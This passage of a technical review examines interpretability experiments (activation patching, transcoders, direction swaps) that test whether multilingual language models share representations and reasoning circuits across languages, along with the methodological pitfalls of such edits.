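Geiger and colleagues had met a related problem in a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Swapping the values of one subspace between inputs always had the effect predicted if it encoded whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second search split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words, so it did not hold the abstract relation. A single direction has less room to store separate words, and one that works for many nouns must capture at least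 something they have in common.

Boguraev and colleagues give two answers. The first is that number directions still work when the verbs change from "is" and "are" to "has" and "have", which is good evidence that the directions do more than align two particular verbs. But this test changes only the verbs and keeps the same subjects, so the model could still be relying on an alignment between "men" and "uomini".

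The objection is stronger for the other two constructions. Many of the names in the gender sentences are nearly the same across languages, such as "Maria" in German, Italian, Portuguese and Romanian, and these sentences had no new-label test. In the filler-gap sentences, the contrast in each language depends on a single pair of words or short phrases, such as "that" and "what", and most of the new-label comparisons with random labels were not significant.

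Boguraev and colleagues' second answer is less convincing. They argue that aligning translated words alone would not produce more transfer between languages with similar grammar. But models may well align words better between related languages, and the paper's own measurements show that languages with similar grammar also have more words of common origin.

Words also affect transfer within a single language. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, moved directions between English constructions, for example from questions to sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked". The directions transferred much better than the controls, but at most positions they worked better when both constructions were about people or both were about things. In questions, this difference determines whether "who" or "what"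 is used. A direction can therefore carry both some general grammar and some information about particular words, and the same may be true across languages.

Changing the subjects as well as the verbs would better distinguish a shared representation of number from an alignment of particular words. Researchers could learn a number direction from English sentences about men, boys and doctors, then test it on Italian sentences about objects and animals whose English names never appeared in training. The direction should still change the verb if it captures a shared representation of number, but not if it depends on aligned words.

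## Circuits for facts and multi-step reasoning across languages

A model could represent meanings the same way in two languages without using the same computations on them. It might store SMALL and LARGE once but find opposites with one circuit in English text and another in French. Most of the edits so far changed a noun, a sentiment or a grammatical property, so they provide little evidence either way. To test for a shared computation, researchers have to change one of its steps, ideally using representations from another language, and check whether the other steps still work.

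Experiments that edit hidden states give fairly convincing evidence of a language-agnostic latent space for one-step facts and relations. The evidence for longer reasoning is thinner, and most of it comes from removing or amplifying parts of a model rather than moving an intermediate result between languages.

### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of 30 million features that imitates the model's feed-forward steps. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

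$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\ell'}$$

Here $z_\ell$ lists how active the features of layer ℓ are, the matrices $W^{\ell \to \ell'}$ hold what each feature adds at layer ℓ′, and $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the imitation of the feed-forward output at layer ℓ′. The researchers used the transcoder to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others on a given prompt. The graph describes the imitation, so they tested it by editing the same features in Haiku itself.

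The graphs for the three prompts look much alike. Features for small size at the word "small", "petit" or "小" and antonym features at the last token lead to features that promote words for LARGE, while language features determine which word the model writes. The researchers swapped each of these parts in turn:

| Part replaced | Where | Source of the new features | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation (antonym) | Middle layers, last token | English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
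| Word ("small") | Early features, at the word itself | English prompt with "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | First few layers, last token | Features for another language | The answer in that language |

The first edit is the most informative. It used the synonym operation from an English prompt, and the model applied it to a French or Chinese word and answered in that word's language. The features for LARGE became less active while those for SMALL did not change, as expected if the edit replaced only the operation.

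But the edit had to be unnaturally strong. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activity in the English prompt, and the answer changed only at about four times or more. This threshold was similar in all three languages. If the features belonged mainly to an English circuit, English should have needed a weaker edit than Chinese, so the similar thresholds are modest evidence against an English-centred account of this step. However, the features inserted for the operation and the word always came from English prompts, so the experiment does not show that French or Chinese features would have worked as well.

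The measurements also suggest that the languages share features only partially. Of 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. The multilingual features for LARGE often had stronger direct links to "large" or "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses multilingual features with English as the default output, which is close to what Qian and Scherrer found in Gemma.

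The researchers acknowledge that their graphs omit part of the mechanism. The antonym features seem to act partly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graphs cannot show because attention patterns are taken as given. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Their technique for editing features also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they regard changes in the model's output as the best validation.

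To see whether the pattern extends beyond "small", they compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on translations of the same paragraphs. The overlap was largest in the middle layers. According to Anthropic's summary, the proportion of shared features in Haiku is more than twice that in a smaller model. This makes it less likely that the antonym prompts are a special case, but the comparison measures overlap and doesn't test whether the model uses the same steps in each language.

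### A shared stage without English

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models to test whether a shared stage depends on English. They trained four 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up from 20% to 90% of the text, depending on the model. They trained a fifth model on equal amounts of the other four languages, with no English. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, which avoids a mostly English dictionary.

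They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. If $p_l(f)$ is the share of feature *f*'s active text sequences that are in language *l*, the score for five languages is

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally to French and German scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1. Average scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, whatever the share of English. The model without English showed the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. A smaller set of 4-layer models, trained on simple stories, did not show this pattern.

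Harrasse and colleagues conclude that shared representations come from the architecture rather than from a dominant language. The result is good evidence that features active in several languages don't require English. It is weaker evidence for shared meaning, since a feature that responds to commas in every language would also score 1. Attribution graphs help somewhat, because they show multilingual features contributing to particular predictions, such as the word that follows "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four". However, these contributions are again calculated within the imitation.

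The edits test a different claim, that late-layer features help to choose the output language. Harrasse and colleagues set the late-layer features of one language to zero and added those of another, with values taken from a translated prompt. The equivalent word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, which supports the claim, but it usually reached first place only after further feature edits or a search over strengths.

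In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German and found that the features that changed most were mainly in the late layers. Activating groups of these features sometimes helped the model retrieve the right answer. Neither experiment moved a middle-layer feature from a run in one language into a run in another, so the evidence for a shared stage that doesn't use English is still feature overlap and the graphs.

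### Recalling a fact with a relation from another language

A factual prompt such as "The capital of France is" has a subject (France) and a relation (capital of), and the model has to find the object (Paris). In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find out when each part reaches the last token. They studied two decoder-only models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), as well as mT5, which processes the prompt with a separate encoder.

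They copied the last token's hidden state from an English donor prompt, one layer at a time, in three arrangements:

| Donor prompt | Recipient prompt | Informative answer | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | The relation, but not the object |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | "Berlin", in English | The output language, but not the object |
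| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | "París", in Spanish | The relation, but not the output language |

All three answers were common in the decoder-only models, but at different depths. The relation reaches the last token first, the output language follows, and then the model extracts the object. In mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same time, and the third answer was rare. Fierro and colleagues suggest this is because mT5's decoder can attend to the same finished encoding of the prompt at every layer, so it doesn't need to collect the relation and the language in stages.

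In the third arrangement, the copied state might contain the concept PARIS rather than the relation "capital of", with later layers expressing PARIS in Spanish. The second arrangement makes this unlikely, because a state containing PARIS but no language would have produced "París" there too, and the model seldom gave that answer.

The patches show that a relation from an English prompt can act on a subject that the model read in another language. The answer can come out in either language, depending on the layer. This would be difficult if the model used separate circuits for English and Spanish facts. For some languages, the English relation worked better in the middle layers than the relation from the recipient's own prompt. However, as in the antonym experiment, the donors were always English, so the results are consistent with either an English-centred space or a language-agnostic one.

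Fierro and colleagues contrast their order with the one that Dumas and colleagues found in word translation, where the output language arrives before the concept. The two orders differ less than this suggests, because in both tasks the output language reaches the last token before the content of the answer does. Fierro and colleagues add an earlier stage for the relation. The translation experiments could not show when the model recognised the task, because both prompts asked for a translation. The output language is also part of the task in translation, whereas in factual recall the model needs the relation to find the answer and the language only to express it.

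This order is also relevant to whether models recall facts in English and then translate them. If they did, some layers should hold the English answer before the output language is settled, and copying the state from those layers into a Spanish prompt should produce "París". In the second arrangement, it seldom did. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports logit-lens results that seem to show the opposite. The English answer ranked highest on average at layer 21, and the answer in the target language overtook it only in the last layers. The paper therefore proposes separate edits to repair the recall step and the translation step.

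The two studies are hard to compare, because one relies on patching and the other on a lens that is biased toward English. Fierro and colleagues did not test models like Llama, which were trained on far less multilingual text and might translate from English more often. They used only facts that a model recalled correctly, which for EuroLLM left 2,332 facts in English but 308 in Korean. Their result describes successful recall, and a model may work differently when it fails.

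### Questions that take two steps

Answering "the capital of the state containing Dallas" requires finding Texas and then its capital. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Haiku takes both steps by replacing its features for Texas with features for California from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", so the second step uses the intermediate result. Their attribution graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that a memorised shortcut contributes alongside the two steps. The experiment used only English. A multilingual version would take the California features from a French prompt and check whether the model still answers "Sacramento" to the English prompt.

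Sun, Huang and colleagues studied multi-step questions across languages in Qwen2.5-7B in *Bridging the Language Gap* (AAAI 2026). When asked in English for the capital of the actor Anna Faris's country of citizenship, the model answered "Washington", but in Italian it answered "Toronto". They estimated which neurons and attention heads mattered most for questions like this, and found that seven of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. One of the shared heads attended to information about America in the English prompt and Canada in the Italian one.

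When they then amplified the neurons for America tenfold in the Italian run and changed those for Canada by the same amount in the opposite direction, the model answered "Washington". This resembles the Texas swap, but across languages, since the neurons for America are also active in English, Chinese and Arabic, and the model could use them for the second reasoning step in Italian.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model stores the facts once and fails in weaker languages because attention heads route information wrongly. The example does not quite fit this explanation. If the model had only confused the countries, it should have answered "Ottawa", the capital of Canada, so something else also went wrong in the Italian run. The edit inserts AMERICA directly, so it tests the second step but not whether the first step, from Anna Faris to her country, works the same way in both languages.

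Their other tests show that the components matter, but not that languages share a representation. Disabling 50 neurons or 40 heads from the circuit reduced accuracy to near zero, while disabling random ones had little effect. In the reverse test, the researchers disabled all the neurons and then restored about 500 from the circuit for "Washington", which brought accuracy back above 60%. If the answer to every test question was "Washington", restoring neurons that promote that word regardless of the question would also raise accuracy.

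Another edit suppressed neurons specific to Italian and activated neurons specific to Chinese. The model then answered an Italian question correctly in Chinese. Like the language swap in Haiku, this supports the idea that the model represents the fact separately from the output language.

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese questions. Average accuracy in eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, including gains in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. Sun and colleagues take these gains as evidence that they repaired a shared mechanism. But fine-tuning the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised accuracy to 17.6%, about two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning the top 40. Much of the transfer therefore seems to come from extra practice on two-step questions rather than from repairing particular heads.

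*Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results in two much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers kept only questions for which the model knew both facts separately and could not guess the answer from part of the question, which makes memorised shortcuts less likely. Even so, Llama answered only 35% of the two-step questions correctly in English.

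They looked for heads that matter when the model must work out the intermediate entity, but not when the prompt supplies it. Each head's score was

$$\text{score} = z(I_{\text{first}}) + z(I_{\text{both}}) - z(I_{\text{second}})$$

where $I$ is the head's estimated importance for the first step alone, for the full question or for the second step alone, and $z$ puts the three on a common scale. Heads that scored highly in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish formed a general pool. The researchers then set those heads aside and picked the top 4% of the remaining heads for each language.

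The language-specific pools hardly overlapped. Their average Jaccard index was 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen, which Kim and colleagues interpret as evidence of separate circuits for each language alongside a shared one. But the procedure removed the heads common to all five languages before measuring the overlap. Two random selections of 4% would have an expected index of about

$$\frac{0.04}{2 - 0.04} \approx 0.02$$

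so the low figure for Llama is not surprising. Later filters made the pools smaller, which lowers the chance level too, but the index alone is weak evidence for language-specific reasoning. The better evidence is that disabling a language's own pool also made correct answers much less probable.

Disabling the general pool harmed two-step answers 39 to 89 times as much as disabling random heads from the same layers. Amplifying the pool in another language corrected up to 51.7% of the questions that a model had answered correctly only in English. The models therefore probably had the facts and a working mechanism for reaching the answer in those languages, but used the mechanism too weakly. However, amplification increases whatever a head already outputs in the Korean run, so it does not test whether the later layers of an English run could use that output.

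One of the checks comes closer to such a test. Kim and colleagues took a hidden state from a Korean question about the capital of Rod Laver's country and inserted it into an English prompt designed to elicit descriptions. The model began to describe Australia, the intermediate answer. But the Korean question gave the tennis player's name in English, and the main experiments also used English starting names in every language. The model could have connected "Rod Laver" with Australia using English knowledge before Korean played any part. The researchers report that translating the names made little difference to their main results, but a single success was enough to pass this check.

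### Removing language components during arithmetic

Maths word problems usually take several steps, so they test reasoning better than factual questions do. Zhao and colleagues found that removing language-specific directions slightly improved performance on these problems, and they take this as evidence that reasoning and language are separable.

How they found the directions limits what the result can show. At each layer, they averaged the last token's hidden state over many problems in each language and put the averages side by side in a matrix *M*, with one column per language. They then split it into a part that all languages share and a part that varies:

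$$\min_{M_a,\,M_s,\,\Gamma}\left\| M - M_a \mathbf{1}^\top - M_s \Gamma^\top \right\|_F^2$$

Here $M_a$ is a single shared vector, the columns of $M_s$ are language-specific directions perpendicular to it, and $\Gamma$ gives how far each language lies along them. The edit removes $M_s$, which comes from averages over many problems and so mostly captures what German states have in common, such as a signal to write German. A German-specific code for one number or operation would largely disappear in the average, so the edit would leave it in place and the model could still use it.

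When Zhao and colleagues strengthened the language-specific directions instead of removing them, accuracy fell, most steeply in QwQ-32B, a model trained for long written reasoning. This fits their view that language-specific signals interfere with reasoning. But removing the directions also shifts answers towards English, in which these models usually do better, and strengthening them would shift answers away from it.

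Punglia and colleagues tested this alternative without editing hidden states. They left each problem in its original language but switched the worked examples and the cue for the answer to English or Chinese. This produced the same trade-off, with higher accuracy but fewer answers in the language of the problem. The gain from the edit may therefore come mostly from changing the language the model reasons in.

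A shift to English cannot explain all of the gains, because some models also improved on English problems. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 14 more of the 250 English problems, raising its accuracy from 79.2% to 84.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on English pronoun puzzles rose from 73% to 78%. These gains suggest that the edit sometimes helps for reasons unrelated to multilingual processing. The Qwen3 models are also a poor test of reasoning in other languages, because even without the edit their output matched the language of the problem only about 27% of the time.

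In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed whole components instead of directions. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers called an expert exclusive to a language if tokens from that language dominated its use. They then blocked the router from choosing those experts in the early, middle or late layers.

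The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the maths problems when the researchers blocked a language's own experts. The last column shows the share of answers in the right language, which was 90.9% without the edit.

| Layers | All eight languages | Swahili | Bengali | Average of the other six | Right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −11.4 | −48.0 | −31.2 | −2.0 | 92.0% |
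| Middle | −0.9 | −6.8 | −0.8 | +0.1 | 90.6% |
| Late | −6.1 | −34.4 | −12.4 | −0.3 | 56.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that early layers handle understanding, middle layers work independently of language, and late layers determine the output language. In the sample answers, the model misread the problems' conditions after early edits and mixed languages after late edits, which supports the roles proposed for those layers. For French, blocking the late experts cut the share of answers in French from 88.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy rose slightly.

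The middle-layer result is less informative than it looks because the model has far fewer language-exclusive experts there. Blocking a few experts would do little harm even if the rest processed each language in its own way. Blocking equal numbers of experts at every depth would remove this problem. However, an expert that serves several languages can still apply different directions to each. The large average accuracy losses in the early and late layers come almost entirely from Swahili and Bengali, and Swahili lost accuracy in the middle layers too.

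The researchers also tried the opposite, nudging the router in the middle layers towards experts associated with English. This raised average accuracy across six languages by 1.9 percentage points on another set of maths problems, while nudging the router towards Chinese experts raised it by 0.7. The scores move in steps of 0.8 points, which suggests 125 problems per language. If so, the model solved nine more problems in Swahili with the English nudge, and at most two more in any other language. The result is encouraging for Swahili, but the changes in the other languages are too small to show that middle-layer experts are interchangeable between languages.

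### Hidden reasoning and written reasoning

The most direct cross-language edits, on antonyms and facts, test only one-step relations. The two-step studies edit an intermediate stage, but they do not copy an intermediate result from a run in one language into a run in another and check that the model completes the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use multi-step problems, but their edits remove or reroute components, and many of the models write out their reasoning. A model that writes its steps in English can solve a Thai problem without any shared internal representation for hidden reasoning, because it can read its own English text.

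Liu and colleagues, who compared hidden states on maths problems in 11 languages, also measured how much of the work happens before the model writes it down. They cut off a model's written reasoning partway and asked for the answer. Let $a(r)$ be the share of problems solved after a fraction *r* of the reasoning, and $g(r)$ the share of those correct cases in which the answer had already appeared in the text. Their score is

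$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

which is high when the model can give the right answer before writing it. On school problems, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili, although part of this may be memory of a well-known set of problems. On competition problems, it scored 0.06 in English and even less in the other languages. Hidden computation of whole answers is therefore easy to find only on simple problems. On hard ones, much of the reasoning passes through the written text, where a patch to one hidden state can affect only a small part of it.

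A design for testing such reasoning already exists for a single language. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies hidden states from a run in which the model writes out its solution to a maths problem into a run in which it is asked for only the answer. Moving the states between languages would be straightforward, for example from a Spanish solution to a Japanese prompt. But both languages write numbers with the same digits, so copying a state that contains the finished answer "42" would produce the right answer without any shared reasoning. Researchers would have to copy an intermediate result, such as the number of eggs left after breakfast, into a Japanese problem with a different price per egg, and check whether the model multiplies it by the new price.

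## Why a successful edit may not show a shared space

If that experiment worked, and a model multiplied a number of eggs from a Spanish run by a price from a Japanese prompt, it would be the first demonstration that a model's later layers can use a Spanish intermediate result in a Japanese problem. It would not prove that the model has a shared space, because an edit tests how a model responds to a state that researchers put there, while the shared-space hypothesis is about what the model does without intervention. An edit can also fail in a model that does have a shared space.

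### States that no text produces

A model's later layers learned to process hidden states from real text, and those states fill only a small part of the space. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* that sentence-level states at layer 8 of four small models effectively occupied between 43 and 67 of the 768 available dimensions. Most of the vectors that an edit could produce are therefore unlike anything the later layers have processed, and the response to them may be a poor guide to how those layers process real text.

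Several of the edits so far probably pushed hidden states outside their normal range. Brinkmann and colleagues usually had to set grammatical features far above any value that real text produces, and the antonym edit in Claude 3.5 Haiku worked only at about four times the features' normal activity. Patching copies states from real prompts, but an average over 42 language pairs is a vector that no text produces. Even a single copied state ends up in an unnatural context, with BOOK at one position and traces of LEMON at the others.

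The best reply is that an unfamiliar state should usually produce nonsense, not the Chinese word for the donor's concept. This reply is strong for the averaged patches, where the model could output any of thousands of words and outputs the predicted one about as often as in ordinary translation. It is weaker for edits with few possible outcomes, such as a rise or fall in sentiment. Unfamiliar states also make failures harder to interpret, since a strong edit can disrupt a computation that does use a shared code. Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting how far the edited state lies from natural ones and by looking for the weakest edit that works.

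### Waking a dormant pathway

Swapping a single direction can change the output through a pathway that carries nothing in ordinary use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that takes a number *x* and returns it. The network has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

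Unit 1 holds *x*, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 is dormant: it is always 0, although the output would respond if it changed. Unit 3 does the work. Let the recipient's input be 1 and the donor's 5, so that their hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the donor's value of unit 1 leaves the output at 1, and so does copying unit 2, which is 0 in both runs. But now swap along the direction halfway between these two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

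$$h \leftarrow (1,0,1) + \left(\tfrac{5}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)v = (3,2,1), \qquad \text{output} = 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$$

The output now matches the donor's, although unit 3 still holds 1. The difference between the two inputs came from unit 1, and the effect on the output came through unit 2. Someone looking only at the output would conclude that the network represents *x* along *v*.

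Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. Their sentences name two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model needs information about which of the two names came first. The researchers trained one direction to carry this information inside the feed-forward step of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream just after that step. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

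| What the patch replaced | Inside the feed-forward step | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole set of activations | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the feed-forward step, as in the toy network, most of the edit's effect disappears when the part of the direction that cannot change the output is removed. The step has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because each of its dimensions affects some later component and everything the model adds at that position passes through it.

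Geiger and other developers of distributed alignment search, the method that found these directions, reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) calculate that unit 3, the direction everyone agrees is genuine, would also fail the same test. If we remove the part of that direction that has no effect on the output and patch along the rest, the output rises only from 1 to 1.8.

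That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. A swap along a direction requires rescaling that part to length one, and it then gives the full 5. The matching part of the "illusory" direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because the three units affect the output only through one combination. The toy network is therefore too small for this test to distinguish a good direction from a bad one, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

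Their other objections are stronger. The model gets about 92% of the sentences right, but the feed-forward direction changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases, so they consider this a failed search rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with this much influence would together change the answer.

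In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that such a direction may only reproduce the donor's answer, and that a fair test should use facts the direction was not trained on.

Whether a pathway counts as dormant also depends on how the network is described. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, after a rotation of the toy network's units, the "illusory" direction plays the genuine role. They rely on the assumption that attention heads and feed-forward steps are meaningful parts with different functions, citing earlier findings that attention heads tend to handle names and other text from the prompt, while feed-forward steps help to recall facts. They also found an effective direction after replacing the feed-forward weights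 with random numbers, which suggests that such directions depend little on what the model learned in those weights.

Most of the multilingual experiments avoid this problem. Some replace the whole hidden state, so they don't need to choose a direction, and Boguraev and colleagues learned their grammatical directions in the residual stream. But a similar problem could still arise across languages. A direction learned from English might change Bulgarian verbs because one part of it varies with grammatical number in Bulgarian and another part activates English mechanisms that Bulgarian text never uses. Researchers could check this by measuring whether ordinary Bulgarian sentences vary along the part of the direction that affects the verb.

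### Enough to change the answer, but perhaps unused

A successful patch that supplies BOOK shows that the model can use the copied state, but the model may normally rely on something else. Suppose that when a model translates BOOK from French to Chinese normally, "书" gets a score of 6, with 5 points from a French-to-Chinese circuit and 1 from a shared code. If the patch uses an average over donors that exclude French, the French-to-Chinese circuit adds nothing and "书" scores only 1. The model still writes "书" if every other word scores less, so the patch succeeds every time even though the shared code normally supplies only a sixth of the score.

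Comparing accuracy would not reveal this, because the model gives the same word in both runs. Körner and colleagues compared patched and ordinary translation by whole-word accuracy, so their results are compatible with a model that relies heavily on a shared code or one that barely uses it. Comparing the candidate words' scores would be more informative. In this example, the patch would sharply reduce the margin, whereas a model that relied on the shared code would keep most of it.

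The best way to answer this objection is to remove the shared part from an ordinary run and measure how the translation changes. Feucht and colleagues come closest to this test. They disabled the heads that copy concepts, and translation got worse. However, those heads might represent concepts differently in each language. A more direct experiment would remove only the component that makes edits work when the inserted hidden state comes from another language. A small effect would still be ambiguous, because a model with two ways to produce the translation can use the other when one is removed.

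*Can you map it to English?* (2025) copies hidden states from the English version of a multiple-choice question into a run where the model answered wrongly in another language. The English state may correct the answer because it represents the question better, or only because it already contains the answer's letter or wording. The study therefore adds a control patch and treats a question as inconclusive if the control also produces the right answer. The effect of interest is the difference between the share of answers changed by the English patch and the share changed by the control.

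### Available here, computed elsewhere

In a layer sweep, a successful patch at layer 16 shows only that the concept is available by that layer. It may not have formed there, since it could have just arrived from another position.

Edits to the model's weights can mislead in the same way. Researchers had found that they could make a model state a false fact by editing a layer that did not seem to store the true one. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, these weight edits were nearly equivalent to an edit along one direction of the feed-forward activations, and the effect vanished without the part of that direction that the rest of the model does not use. The edits can therefore work by creating a new pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

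Comparing a layer's input and output gives a better idea of where the model computes something. In GPT-2 small, Wu, Geiger and colleagues searched for a direction encoding the order of the two names at several points around layer 8. Swapping the best direction they found changed the answer as intended in about 11% of cases in the residual stream before the layer, 48% in the output of the layer's attention step, and 69% in the residual stream after it. So the attention step probably supplies much of the signal. The multilingual layer sweeps of whole hidden states cannot separate these contributions.

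Failed edits are just as easy to overinterpret. In the same experiment, editing any single attention head at layer 8 had a success rate of about zero, and editing the two most important heads together succeeded less than 20% of the time. The signal was spread over many heads, so testing them one at a time would have missed it.

Zhou and colleagues found another kind of false negative. They first patched one layer at the last token of prompts such as "La capitale de la France est". Even with a donor from the same French model, the log-probability of the donor's capital rose by only about 0.07. When they instead patched the country's name from an early layer onwards, same-model donors raised the probability of the right capital in 76 to 98% of cases, depending on the language. Without the same-model test, a failed patch from another language would have looked like evidence against a shared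 code.

Qian and Scherrer rarely turned Nynorsk into Swedish by patching late layers. This result also shows a limit only on what the last token does, not on what the model represents.

### Mappings that can fit anything

Some edits first convert the hidden state into new coordinates. If $\phi$ is a reversible mapping, researchers can compute $\phi(h)$ and $\phi(h_D)$, copy some of the donor's coordinates into $\phi(h)$, and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. When $\phi$ is a rotation, this is the subspace swap that researchers use with learned grammatical directions, but the method also allows more complex mappings.

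Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, without limits on $\phi$, such edits can make almost any network appear to follow any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof mainly requires that different inputs produce different hidden states and that the hidden states can lead to every output. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then identify the input from its hidden state, compute the value of any variable the researcher chooses, and output that value as a coordinate. The reverse mapping returns a hidden state that leads to the required answer.

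For a multilingual model, this means that $\phi$ could map unrelated French and Chinese codes for BOOK to the same new coordinate. Swapping that coordinate would work perfectly, even though the shared concept would exist only in the mapping.

The problem also arises in practice. On the task with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% success in language models with random weights. They also found near-perfect mappings for the smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. As training progressed, however, simpler mappings were enough, so we can still learn something about the model from how complex the mapping has to be.

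The proof does not cover linear mappings, which is the best reply on behalf of most existing work. But that reply assumes that models encode the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes do not. Linear methods need controls too, since Arora and colleagues found effective directions in an untrained model. Much of the multilingual literature has little exposure to this problem because it fits no mapping to the desired answers:

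| What researchers fit before the edit | Examples | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only an average of copied states | Dumas and colleagues, Körner and colleagues, Fierro and colleagues, Qian and Scherrer | None from a flexible mapping |
| A difference between average states | Schut and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues | The difference may include more than the intended property |
| A subspace that separates languages | Zhao and colleagues, Punglia and colleagues | The same |
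| A dictionary that reconstructs states | Brinkmann and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues, Harrasse and colleagues | The choice of features and edit strengths |
| One direction, trained to change the answer | Boguraev and colleagues | Fitting the answers, though a single direction has little room for this |
| A rotation between two models | Zhou and colleagues | Hiding a difference between two separate codes |

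Dictionary features can also mislead. Boguraev and colleagues cite findings that such methods yield interpretable features even in untrained models, and that the features differ from one training run to the next. For the trained grammatical directions, the best protection is still to test them on a language that was not used to fit them.

### An edit that brings languages together

An edit may create the alignment that researchers then measure. In *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons whose activity best predicts that a text is in Spanish. They fixed the top 2,000 in Aya-8B and PolyLM-13B, and the top 100 in Bloom-7B, at their average values for Spanish text. They then ran translations of the same 1,012 sentences through the original and edited models and compared the final layers. They repeated this for English, German, French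 and Japanese.

| | Aya-8B | Bloom-7B | PolyLM-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance between languages, original | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| The same after the edit | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase matching, original model | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrase matching, edited model | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase matching between the two models | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The edit drew all 22 languages in the comparison closer to each other, not just to Spanish. Some of this could be a side effect of geometry. For example, two perpendicular states of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding the same vector of length 2, perpendicular to both, raises it to 0.8, although the states have no more meaning in common than before.

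Geometry probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the edit also made a sentence's translation easier to find. For Spanish queries in Aya-8B, the median gain in accuracy across languages was 32%. Fixing randomly chosen neurons at the same values lowered accuracy in Aya-8B and PolyLM-13B. The edit may have removed language-specific differences that were hiding a shared meaning.

But the edit also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, and the edited model's states no longer matched the original model's states well, even within one language (see the last row of the table, where the paraphrase figures are for the Spanish edit). Sundar and colleagues conclude that the edit moves every language into a new space.

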